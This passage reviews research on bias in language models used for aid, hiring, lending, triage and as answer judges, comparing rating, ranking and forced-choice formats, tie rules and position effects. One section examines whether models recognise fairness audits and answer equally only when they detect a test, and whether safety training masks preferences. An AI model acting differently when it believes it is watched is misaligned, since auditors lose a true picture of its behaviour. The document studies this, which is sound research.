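When given "Prefer not to answer" as a third option, Llama-3.1-70B chose it for 2% of the comparisons in StereoSet, 20% in RedditBias and more than 90% in BBQ and in the distribution of benefits. The models may recognise discrimination as the issue more easily in a question about who should receive a kidney than in one about which sentence is odd.

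Marcuzzi and colleagues call the effect on the models' preferences marginal, because the answers that remain are often about as skewed as before. That description fits StereoSet, where most of the gaps hardly changed, but on BBQ the gender gap fell by more than 5 points for nine of the ten main models.

Their measure also leaves out neutral answers, just as some researchers drop ties from a win rate. For the distribution of benefits, Llama-3.1-70B's gap among the remaining answers was still 33 points. But the model gave a definite answer in only 8% of cases, so women's lead as a share of all answers cannot have been more than 8 points, compared with 77 when the model had to choose. The 33-point gap matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a preference, but an employer or hospital would care more about the 8-point limit, provided it has a fair way to decide the other 92%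 of cases.

Models do not reliably choose at random when asked to, so an ordinary random number generator would be fairer and cheaper. When told to give a random answer, Llama-3.1-70B still favoured women by 72 points in the distribution of benefits, and the gap for gpt-oss-120b was 11 points.

### Does safety training hide the preference?

Bai and colleagues suggest why GPT-4 does well on direct questions but still makes stereotypical choices. Models learn associations between groups and traits from their training text, and developers then train them to avoid openly racist or sexist answers. This further training may teach a model to reject the statement that women are bad managers without removing the association between men and management. When the model has to match Ben and Julia with two workshops, neither answer is openly sexist, so the association can determine which one it gives.

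Some of their evidence fits this explanation. Models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists, as one would expect if the training responds to questions that look sensitive. GPT-4 also made more stereotypical decisions when its word lists were more stereotypical. Bai and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 617 prompts and estimated that GPT-4 followed the stereotype 61% of the time after a neutral word list and 81% after a completely stereotypical one.

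That link is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. It had just written "Ben" after every word about work, so it may have given Ben the career workshop to be consistent. If it followed the stereotype 61% of the time even after a neutral list, something besides the associations in the list was affecting its decisions.

Marcuzzi and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that direct questions can also reveal these preferences. Bai and colleagues had compared their indirect tests with direct questions that either concerned one person or offered a neutral answer. When Marcuzzi and colleagues asked direct questions, such as whether a man or a woman should get a kidney, and removed the neutral answer, the disparities appeared. If safety training holds a preference back in that case, it does so by making the model decline to choose, and the preference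 returns when the model cannot decline.

The direction of some preferences is also a problem for the explanation, which predicts that comparing will bring out old stereotypes. The results for the workshops and the sentences about schoolboys fit this prediction, but Rozado's models favoured women for mortgages and promotions, and most of Marcuzzi and colleagues' models favoured women and Black people when distributing benefits. Safety training may have created these preferences instead of hiding them. Rozado suggests that they could come from the training text, the people who write and rate example answers, or the instructions those people receive, but did not test any of these.

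Bai and colleagues say they can only offer hypotheses about the mechanism. They suggest that the difference between relative and absolute decisions may come from training. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on their choices, which may amplify biases that affect comparisons in particular.

None of these studies compared a model before and after safety training in both formats. An experiment could have both versions score matched people on the same scale, first one at a time and then side by side. If training hides a preference that comparison brings out, the gap between groups should shrink much more when people are scored one at a time than when they are scored side by side. If training weakens the preference itself, both gaps should shrink. If the preference comes from the training, the model should not show it in either format before training.

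## Audits of aid, hiring, lending and triage that vary the format

Researchers have tested overlapping sets of language models for bias against women and ethnic minorities and reached opposite conclusions. The age of the models may explain some of the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues found that racial bias reversed direction between older and newer models. But audits of GPT-3.5 alone have also produced conflicting results, and Lukk suspected that the question format was responsible.

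Lukk's benchmark, FairFund-Bench, gives the same models the same requests for financial help in several formats. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, then tested whether the benchmark's main result also holds for hiring, lending and medical triage.

### Transparent and disguised bundles

Lukk wrote 15 stories about people who needed money for medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content. Each story has five versions that differ in what caused the problem. In one story, the writer has lost the use of a car and fallen two months behind on rent, and the causes include an accident, neglected repairs and drink-driving. The name on each request signals one of four racial groups and one of two genders, which makes 600 requests in all. Lukk chose names that people had rated as similarly competent and hardworking,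 so that a gap between groups would be less likely to reflect differences in those ratings.

Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5 for funding priority, ranked the requests within bundles of two, four or five by priority, and divided $10,000 among the requests in a bundle.

The bundles that test race contain four requests. A transparent bundle repeats one story four times and changes only the name, for example from Emily Johnson to Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. In a disguised bundle the stories differ too, so the prompt does not look like a test of race. Lukk rotated the names and stories through sets of four prompts:

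| Prompt | First request | Second request | Third request | Fourth request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

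Over the four prompts, each group appears once with each story and once in each position. A moving story or a favourable position therefore helps every group equally, and any remaining gap in the averages should come from the names.

### From a small lead to a small deficit

When the models rated requests one at a time, they scored all three minority groups slightly higher than White claimants. The difference was 0.09 points for Black claimants (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14), 0.06 for Hispanic claimants and 0.05 for Asian claimants. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White claimants (0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants placed level with White claimants. Gender made no detectable difference in the ratings.

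The gap clearly reversed only for Asian claimants. Black claimants, who had the largest lead in the ratings, lost it in the rankings but did not fall behind. The reversal for Asian claimants still matters because a scale effect would not usually reverse a gap. Both prompts asked about funding priority, so a change of criterion does not explain the reversal either.

Both gaps are very small. Ranks from 1 to 4 have a standard deviation of 1.12, so a gap of 0.067 positions is about 0.06 standard deviations, and a White claimant would rank above an Asian one about 52% of the time. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the Asian lead in ratings is 0.05 standard deviations, which Thurstone's formula converts into about 51% wins for the Asian claimant. Switching from rating to ranking would therefore lower the Asian claimant's win rate from about 51% to about 48%.

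Conclusions about effects this small depend heavily on how the researcher calculates uncertainty. Lukk's statistical model allowed for differences between the 14 language models, but not for the possibility that a particular name affects the judgments of all of them. With only ten names per racial group, a few unusual ones could shift an average by several hundredths of a point, so the reported intervals may be too narrow.

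The ranking prompt did not offer ties, but models gave all four claimants the same rank in 6.8% of the transparent race bundles. Lukk left these answers out as invalid. Counting them as ties would reduce the Asian deficit only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the deficit from Lukk's data and found 0.050 positions in transparent bundles and 0.075 in disguised ones.

The models gave people whose problems had an outside cause $469 more, on average, than people who had caused their own problems, and they favored the same group in ratings and rankings. The racial gaps were less stable across formats, possibly because they were much smaller.

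### Dividing $10,000

A model that divides money among claimants can treat them equally without breaking the rules. In transparent bundles that varied race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the race bundles. In disguised bundles, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time for race and 28% for gender.

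The average racial gap was $36 in transparent bundles and $121 in disguised ones, or 1.4% and 4.8% of an equal share of $2,500. Lukk concludes that audits that vary only the name understate the disparities the same models produce in more realistic prompts.

Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so a model that favoured Black claimants and one that favoured White claimants both added to the average. The two figures therefore don't show that minorities received less. For the same reason, chance can only increase the average. Suppose the effects of story and position cancel out, but each award in a disguised bundle still varies by $500 for other reasons, such as a model's reaction to one name combined with one story. With 120 disguised race bundles per model, an unbiased model would show a gap of about $60 between two groups, in one direction or the other. In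 a bundle that the model splits equally, the gap is zero. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 could therefore be noise.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe a similar mistake in an early draft of their study. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the difference between two repeated runs, and took the resulting ratio of 2.4 as evidence of a substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so random variation alone would account for nearly all of that ratio.

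Researchers can measure how much of a gap is noise by giving all the claimants names from the same racial group, dividing them arbitrarily into four sets, and running the same analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran included a placebo test of this kind, but they did not ask models to divide money, so it remains unknown how large a gap chance alone would produce in Lukk's dollar figures.

### The same names on résumés, credit files and patients

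Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients from AgentFairBench and put Lukk's 40 names on them. They asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate each application from 1 to 5, make a yes/no decision on it, and rank applications in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including those for some additional tests.

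Their main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants would reverse between ratings and rankings. The gap did not reverse. Black applicants did only 0.01 standard deviations better in ratings than in rankings, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The main test alone is inconclusive because this interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in the aid study.

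They also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female) in three domains and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the hiring decisions, for example, the rate of yes answers was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for White applicants (interval −0.5 to 0.2).

The ratings look less like a complete absence of bias:

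| Materials | Lead of Black over White applicants, in rating points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, Lukk's 14 models | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Hiring, five newer models | 0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Lending, five newer models | 0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
| Triage, five newer models | 0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 |

The intervals for hiring and lending both exclude zero. Taken alone, the lending result would have a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003, but a single result picked out of 36 comparisons needs a p-value of about 0.0014. The lending lead could still be real despite missing that threshold, and a small lead in the same direction in aid, hiring and lending is more likely to be real than any one of the results would suggest. The lead may also depend on whether the models reason step by step. Vohra and Ravikiran mostly turned this reasoning off, and when they turned it on for two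 models in hiring, the lead fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

Morla and colleagues found a similar disparity when they tested four models on AgentFairBench. In every hiring result that remained significant after correction, names suggesting a White man received the lowest scores. The effects were 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores for the same application. A gap of that size between two matched applicants would be hard to see in single scores, but under Thurstone's formula the favoured applicant would win roughly 55% to 59% of forced choices.

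Errors in matching can be larger than the effects being measured. In a check on the wording of the prompt, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule happened to put Black names on weaker résumés. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points, about seven times the lead they had measured in hiring. The penalty fell to 0.01 when they compared the same résumés.

### What the retest rules out

Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests because a nonsignificant result is not enough to show that a gap is absent or smaller than in an earlier study. They set a margin equal to the published gap, which was 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings, then calculated a 90% interval for the gap in their own data. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, the data rule out a gap as large as the published one in either direction.

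The hiring ratings narrowly passed this test, with an interval that reached 0.084 points. The lending and triage ratings also rule out a lead of 0.090. The first set of hiring rankings was too small to rule out much, so Vohra and Ravikiran expanded it to five times its original size. They disclose that they decided to do this after seeing the first result. In the larger set, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions ahead of White ones, with a 95% interval from −0.044 to 0.060. The 90% interval runs from about −0.036 to 0.052, well inside the margin. In lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only ranking gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so it could have missed a gap of 0.067.

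The hiring result rules out less than it appears to, because it concerns Black applicants, while the reversal and the margin of 0.067 come from Lukk's Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking deficit for Black claimants, so level rankings for Black job applicants agree with the aid study. For Asian applicants, the difference between ratings and rankings in hiring was −0.02 standard deviations, but its interval, from −0.29 to 0.24, is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one Lukk published. Each of the extra rankings also included an Asian name, so the larger set could give a more precise estimate for Asian applicants.

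The rankings that provide these estimates also mix applications of four levels of quality, which disguises the test but gives a slight preference little chance to affect the order. If a judge's noise is 0.3 points and it leans towards one group by 0.05 points, the favoured applicant beats an equally good rival 55% of the time instead of 50%. Against a rival whose application is a full point better, the applicant's chance of winning rises only from 0.9% to 1.3%. The hiring applications seem to have varied widely in quality, because their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points on a five-point scale. Lukk wrote the aid stories to be roughly interchangeable, which gives names more chance to affect the order.

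Quality did not completely determine the rankings, since the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions. A racial preference of similar strength should therefore also have affected them. But differences in quality could have masked a preference as weak as the one in the ratings.

In one of two further checks on whether their study could have missed a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and reran their analysis. It recovered 96% of the largest disparity and 76% of one half that size. For the two smallest, which were closest in size to Lukk's ranking gap, the intervals included zero. This check tests only the statistics. The added disparities did not come from a model reacting to names, so it can't show whether the prompts would have brought out a preference that the models had.

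Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Black claimants led by 0.193 points in the ratings, and Asian claimants were 0.064 positions behind in the rankings, so both gaps had the same direction as the published ones. But both intervals included zero (−0.133 to 0.544 points and −0.173 to 0.044 positions). Even if neither gap existed, both estimates would match the published directions about a quarter of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the aid materials produces the reversal, but the rerun is too imprecise to show that the reversal exists in the newer models, let alone what causes it.

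### Ties between identical applications

Vohra and Ravikiran, unlike Lukk, told the models that equal ranks were allowed. When four applications differed only in a name that signalled race, the models tied them every time. They also tied them every time when the names all came from one racial group and the applications differed in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the applications differed in quality, the models never tied them.

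Vohra and Ravikiran did not include a forced choice because they considered any order among identical applications arbitrary, apart from the effect of position. However, a slight preference for one group would also affect a forced order, and measuring that preference would be the main reason to include one. Rozado's models, for example, clearly favoured women only when they had to choose. All five models in this study tied identical applications when the instructions permitted it, but this does not show whom they would pick for a single vacancy.

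Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that making models rank requests without ties may have produced part of Lukk's reversal. That could be true of transparent bundles, where Lukk's models had to rank four identical requests. It is less convincing for disguised bundles, where the ranking deficit was larger, because models almost never tied the requests in Lukk's disguised bundles and never did in Vohra and Ravikiran's, even when ties were allowed. Differences in quality between the applications seem more likely to explain why the two studies' results differ.

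Models tie less reliably when two applications have equal merit but different wording. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, made pairs of résumés with the same qualifications, reworded one copy, and added signals of race and gender. Nine models could choose a candidate or decline to choose. For nurse practitioner jobs, the results for pairs of Black and White candidates included:

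| Model | Chose the Black candidate | Chose the White candidate | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 8% | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42% | 21% | 38% |

The two weaker models still showed a large gap when they were allowed to decline. When Castleman and colleagues required a choice, the models overall selected White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

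A model that often declines to choose may also miss real differences between candidates. Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equally qualified candidates almost every time. But when one candidate had one extra qualification, it selected that candidate only about half the time, and nearly all its errors were refusals to choose. An employer who used it to avoid discrimination would often fail to identify the better applicant.

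*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) shows the effect of the tie rule even more clearly, because it tested nine models on the same pairs of résumés with ties forbidden and with ties allowed. In each pair, only one résumé had a section on activities and interests, which hinted at an ethnic background in some pairs but not in others. With ties allowed, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs. With ties forbidden, the models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first and also tended to prefer the one with the section. The résumé with the section won 65% of the time when the section gave no hint of ethnicity and between 59% and 63% when it did.

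Under forced choice, Chen and Xiao also found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 in comparisons with Anglo applicants, meaning that the models selected one group only 39% as often as the other. They call this result spurious because it disappeared when they allowed ties. Position and the extra section may well have distorted it, but its disappearance does not prove that it was spurious, because a real preference too slight to break a tie would also disappear. Such a preference would have to be very small, since any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100 when the models scored the résumés separately.

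### Do the models recognise a test?

Lukk suggests that models split money equally in transparent bundles because they detect an audit and respond in a socially desirable way. If so, an audit of matched items would measure how models behave when they detect an audit.

Lukk gives two alternative explanations. Transparent bundles may resemble bias tests in the models' training data, so the models could have learned to give equal answers without inferring anything about the purpose of the prompt. Or the models may be right to treat people equally when their circumstances are the same. Lukk argues against a general habit of splitting money equally, because the models rarely did so when requests differed only in what had caused the problem. But the cause of a problem, unlike a name, can be a reason to give someone more money. An irrelevant detail unrelated to race or gender would be a better control.

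The hobbies and neighbourhoods in Vohra and Ravikiran's study provide that control. The researchers also showed each model, in a new session, one of the requests it had received earlier and asked what the request was for, first as a multiple-choice question and later as a question to answer in its own words.

| What differed between the four applications | Models tied them | Called it a fairness test, multiple choice | Called it a fairness or bias test, own words |
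|---|---|---|---|
| Only a name that signalled race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one racial group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Quality and race | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one racial group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models called the hobby comparison a fairness test as often as the racial one. Every bundle that looked like a test also contained nearly identical applications, and the models tied the applications in those bundles. They may have done so because they recognised a test, because they saw no relevant difference, or both. These data cannot separate the explanations, but they do show that equal treatment extends beyond race and gender.

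The multiple-choice answers are a poor measure of whether models recognized the test. Models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for about three quarters of the bundles that varied only in quality, probably because it was one of the options. Models also gave the answers in their own words only after ranking the applicants, and a model can work out that a prompt was a test when asked, even if it hadn't considered this during the ranking.

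Experiments that change the prompt give more direct evidence. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six models short prompts about physical attributes, such as having long hair, and recorded which pronouns they favoured. Some versions asked for the first word that came to mind, and others asked for the first "gendered pronoun". When the prompts mentioned gender or looked more like test questions, the models shifted from "he" towards "they". Gao and Kreiss say this shift does not require the models to be aware of being tested, because they may have learned that text about gender bias uses different pronouns from other text. Asking for a gendered pronoun also changes the question, so some of the shift may be unrelated to testing.

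Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested an explicit request for fairness on a different kind of bias. They asked coding agents to grade text responses that one model had written but that were labelled as the work of different models. The agents gave higher scores to responses labelled with the names of more capable models. An instruction to rate fairly removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. A request for fairness can therefore make some models more even-handed, but the transparent bundles contained no such request, so this result does not show whether recognising a test caused the equal splits and ties.

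Some of Castleman and colleagues' results count against the idea that models are more careful when a comparison looks like a test. Signalling race and gender through awards and professional associations instead of names made the comparison more obvious, yet the models generally abstained less often and the gap between groups grew. With names alone, the models wrongly preferred White men in 10% of equally qualified pairs and the other groups in 11% or 12%. With awards and associations, they wrongly preferred White men in 14% and the other groups in 22% to 25%. The larger gap need not be a reaction to identity alone, because a model might count an award from an association for Black or female professionals as an additional achievement.

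## How side-by-side judging treats style and order

Most experiments that compare the two formats use chatbot answers and test whether a judge can ignore length and tone. They don't measure disparities between social groups, but the researcher often knows which answer is better and can check whether the judge is right. Related experiments show how much a verdict depends on which item comes first. This order effect can hide a gap between groups or create one.

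### Answers that look better than they are

*The Comparative Trap* tested judges on 319 pairs of answers from a benchmark called LLMBar. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not follow it. For instance, one instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists uses of AI in medicine, finance and elsewhere. The first answer is correct because the instruction was to give a single example, but GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the list for its breadth.

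The judges also assessed ordinary chatbot answers from MT-Bench. In the single format, the answer with the higher score counted as the judge's choice.

| Judge | LLMBar, scored singly | LLMBar, compared | MT-Bench, scored singly | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% right | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

On LLMBar, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than guessing when it compared answers side by side, so it must have been biased toward the misleading answers. Stronger judges lost much less accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 82.8% when rating answers one at a time to 77.7% when comparing them, a drop of 16 items out of 319, and GPT-4o lost 6 items. GPT-4's drop is statistically significant only if it got fewer than about 67 items right in one format and wrong in the other.

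On MT-Bench, comparing answers side by side worked better than rating them one at a time, by 67.9% to 54.6% for GPT-4. But the researchers calculated the single ratings differently on LLMBar and MT-Bench. For LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which almost never produces a tie. For MT-Bench, where the human labels include ties, they used the whole-number score that the judge printed. A tie counted as wrong if the human annotator had a preference, so some of the 13-point advantage may come from using whole-number scores.

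The researchers also tried the weighted scores on 358 pairs of ordinary answers from another benchmark, RewardBench, whose labels contain no ties. GPT-4 was right 88.5% of the time when it scored answers one at a time and 95.8% when it compared them side by side. Comparing therefore seems to help with ordinary answers, even when the single scores are fine-grained, but seems to hurt when an answer's appearance is misleading.

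To find out why comparisons went wrong, the researchers asked a judge to explain each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing. They then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad answer, which suggests that it often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight. The accuracy figures reported with this check match those for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the result may not apply to GPT-4. A similar count for answers scored wrongly one at a time would show whether this problem is specific to comparisons.

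### Assessing each answer before comparing

The researchers' remedy, PREPAIR, keeps the final comparison but has the judge assess each answer separately first:

1. The judge receives the instruction and the first answer, and writes an assessment without giving a score.
2. In a separate prompt, it does the same for the second answer.
3. It then receives the instruction, both answers and both assessments, and chooses the better answer.

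This requires an extra call to the model for each answer, but the user can save the assessments and reuse them in other comparisons.

On LLMBar, PREPAIR raised GPT-4's accuracy from 77.7% to 80.9%, still below its 82.8% with single scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 36% to 54%, slightly above its single-score result. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 67.9% to 65.3%.

The separate prompts seem to matter more than the additional reasoning. When the judge wrote the same kind of assessments while seeing both answers, accuracy on LLMBar was 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 78.4% for GPT-4. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning before a comparison slightly reduced the accuracy of both models.

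In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) train a small judge partly on pairs of answers designed to differ only in whether they meet a criterion, then use it only to judge single answers. Training on the pairs raised the judge's average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 87.9 to 90.4 out of 100.

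Neither study tested its method on social groups. PREPAIR might help if comparing résumés makes a judge miss qualifications it would detect in a single résumé. It would help less with matched résumés, because the two assessments may be almost identical, which would leave the name as the main difference in the final step.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how often changing an answer's style changed a judge's preference. They first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers the judge preferred. A language model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy and academic, or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any errors unchanged. The judge then assessed the pair again.

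| Rewrite of the losing answer | Preference flipped, single scores | Preference flipped, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordy | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

These are averages for four judges, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Large models were no more resistant than small ones. Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models, partly because those models have a strong position bias.

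A scale effect could explain some of this difference. Suppose an assertive rewrite raises a noiseless judge's underlying rating of an answer by 0.3 points, and the losing answers were originally behind by amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1 point. When the judge compares answers side by side, 30% of its preferences flip. When it gives whole-number scores, the 0.3-point increase can raise an answer's score by at most one point, so a losing answer can tie but never win. The flip rate is then zero, even though the assertive tone affects the underlying rating equally in both formats.

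It is unclear how much rounding affected the real scores. Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, as in the LLMBar test, which should make exact ties rare. But in another experiment, judges scoring one at a time gave identical scores to 85% to 93% of pairs of equal quality, which suggests that the scores were rounded at some stage. When judges compared the same pairs side by side, they declared ties only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed them.

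That experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a computer could check, such as the number of paragraphs or the words to include. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. When one answer broke a rule, the larger judges usually recognised the better answer in both formats. When the worse answer was rewritten in an assertive tone, they made many more mistakes in side-by-side comparisons, especially if that answer broke only one or two of the three rules. Their accuracy when scoring answers one at a time hardly changed.

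A rewritten answer that wins the comparison despite scoring lower than its rival when each is rated alone is better evidence of a judgment effect than the flip rates. The lower-scoring answer should lose the comparison unless comparing leads the judge to give more weight to tone or less to the rules.

Preferences for style can also change over time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of MT-Bench answers and found almost no correlation between a judge's choice and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). This is a reason not to assume that newer judges simply prefer the longer answer. It is still consistent with the earlier result, because the wordy rewrites also used more technical and elaborate language.

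### The same answer in two languages

Language is more closely tied to social identity than length or tone are, because it can signal where a writer comes from. Zhou and colleagues studied it using 11,478 multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. The researchers instructed the judges in the prompt to ignore the language.

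The researchers measured a judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus its accuracy when the correct answer was in the other language. A judge that always picks the correct answer scores 0, and one that always picks English scores 100 percentage points. Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English, while a judge trained for multilingual evaluation mostly favoured the language of the question.

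One possible explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to the words. In the results shown for the multilingual judge, differences in perplexity correlated with its preferences at about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. Language still helped predict the judge's choices after the researchers controlled for perplexity, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba.

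Some judges did little better than chance in Yoruba and Swahili, so poor comprehension may explain part of the preference for English. The preference would still disadvantage people who write in those languages. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges also gave lower scores to answers in such languages when rating them one at a time. Their own experiment did not have judges rate answers individually, so it doesn't show whether side-by-side comparison made the disadvantage larger.

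### Where comparing is more reliable

Other results favour comparing. When Landesberg's GPT-5 judge picked a winner among chatbot answers, it agreed with the reference labels 81% of the time in direct comparisons and 75% of the time with separate scores. The 75% excludes pairs whose separate scores tied, and the remaining pairs were probably easier to judge. With ties broken at random, the figures would be about 80% and 60%.

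Side-by-side comparison can also make two judges agree more. For *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two models assess how comforting an answer was and how well it supported the person's own judgment. The judges either scored each answer separately from a human-written reply or rated how far it differed from that reply. They agreed on which of two answers was closer to the human reply 88% of the time when comparing directly and 75% of the time when scoring separately. The correlation between their preferences was 0.71 with direct comparison and 0.36 with separate scores. The human experts who judged Chinese paintings showed a similar but smaller benefit.

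As with human annotators, higher agreement does not show that the judges are right or fair. Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 matched human preferences on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons where the person had not declared a tie, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46.

Repeated comparisons can be unstable too. In Yagubyan's experiment, a majority verdict required an average of 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the majority verdict from all 50. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 76% of the questions.

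Some comparisons also don't fit any single ranking by quality. Tripathi and colleagues found that a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 11% of the samples for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 8% for a 70-billion-parameter one. When the judges ranked three answers, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Whether an applicant ranks above a rival could likewise depend on who else is on the list. A model that assigns each applicant one fixed strength does not allow for this.

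### Verdicts that follow position

A judge with position bias favours an item because of its position in the prompt. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same judgment when shown the same prompt again, so repeating a prompt without changing the order would not have revealed their bias.

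The favoured position depends on the task as well as the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the pairs of news summaries for which a judge chose the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of these pairs and the first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 pairs to 27, but in Yagubyan's experiment it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

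In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three models to choose between résumés of similar quality. The models favoured the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weaker. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only in the best of four quality groups. A judge like this could choose each position half the time overall, and so pass a test like Norman and colleagues', even if it based every verdict on position.

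Position matters less when one item is clearly better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared two chatbots that differed in quality, and the same one won overall in all 10 runs, whichever order the judges saw. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known correct answer. When a judge preferred the same answer in both orders, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. When its preference changed with the order, its first verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Position is therefore likely to matter most for matched résumés.

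### What position does to a gap between groups

Suppose position decides a share q of the verdicts, and one group wins a share w of the rest. If each group comes first equally often, the group wins half of the position-driven verdicts, so its observed win rate is

q/2 + (1 − q)w

With q = 0.4 and w = 0.7, this gives 0.2 + 0.42, or 62%. Balancing the order is fair to both groups, but it reduces the lead from 40 percentage points to 24. If position decides every comparison, the observed rate is 50% whatever the judge would otherwise prefer.

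Unbalanced order can create a gap between groups even when the judge prefers neither. If the judge favours the first item and a group comes first in a share s of the comparisons, its win rate is qs + (1 − q)w. Suppose the judge has no group preference (w = 0.5) and position again decides 40% of verdicts (q = 0.4). A group that always comes first then wins 70% of the time. A group that comes first in 60% of comparisons wins 54%, which is close to some of the gender gaps in hiring audits. The audit of hiring, lending and triage also found a small advantage for the first applicant.

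The résumé experiment shows how much a balanced design can hide. In pairs of one man and one woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the résumé in the favoured position 92.8% of the time. Under the simple formula, position decided about 86% of the verdicts, and the other 14% still went to the favoured position half the time. For women to win 54.8% overall, they must have won about 83% of the verdicts that position didn't decide.

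The estimate depends on how position affects verdicts. The formula assumes that some verdicts depend only on position and the others don't depend on it at all. Position might instead add a fixed bonus to the judge's impression of every résumé in the favoured place. In Thurstone's model, the same results imply that women would win about 66% of the time without that bonus. Either way, the preference for women is much larger than 54.8% suggests. But the experiment used only four men's and four women's names, so some of the preference may be for particular names. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons.

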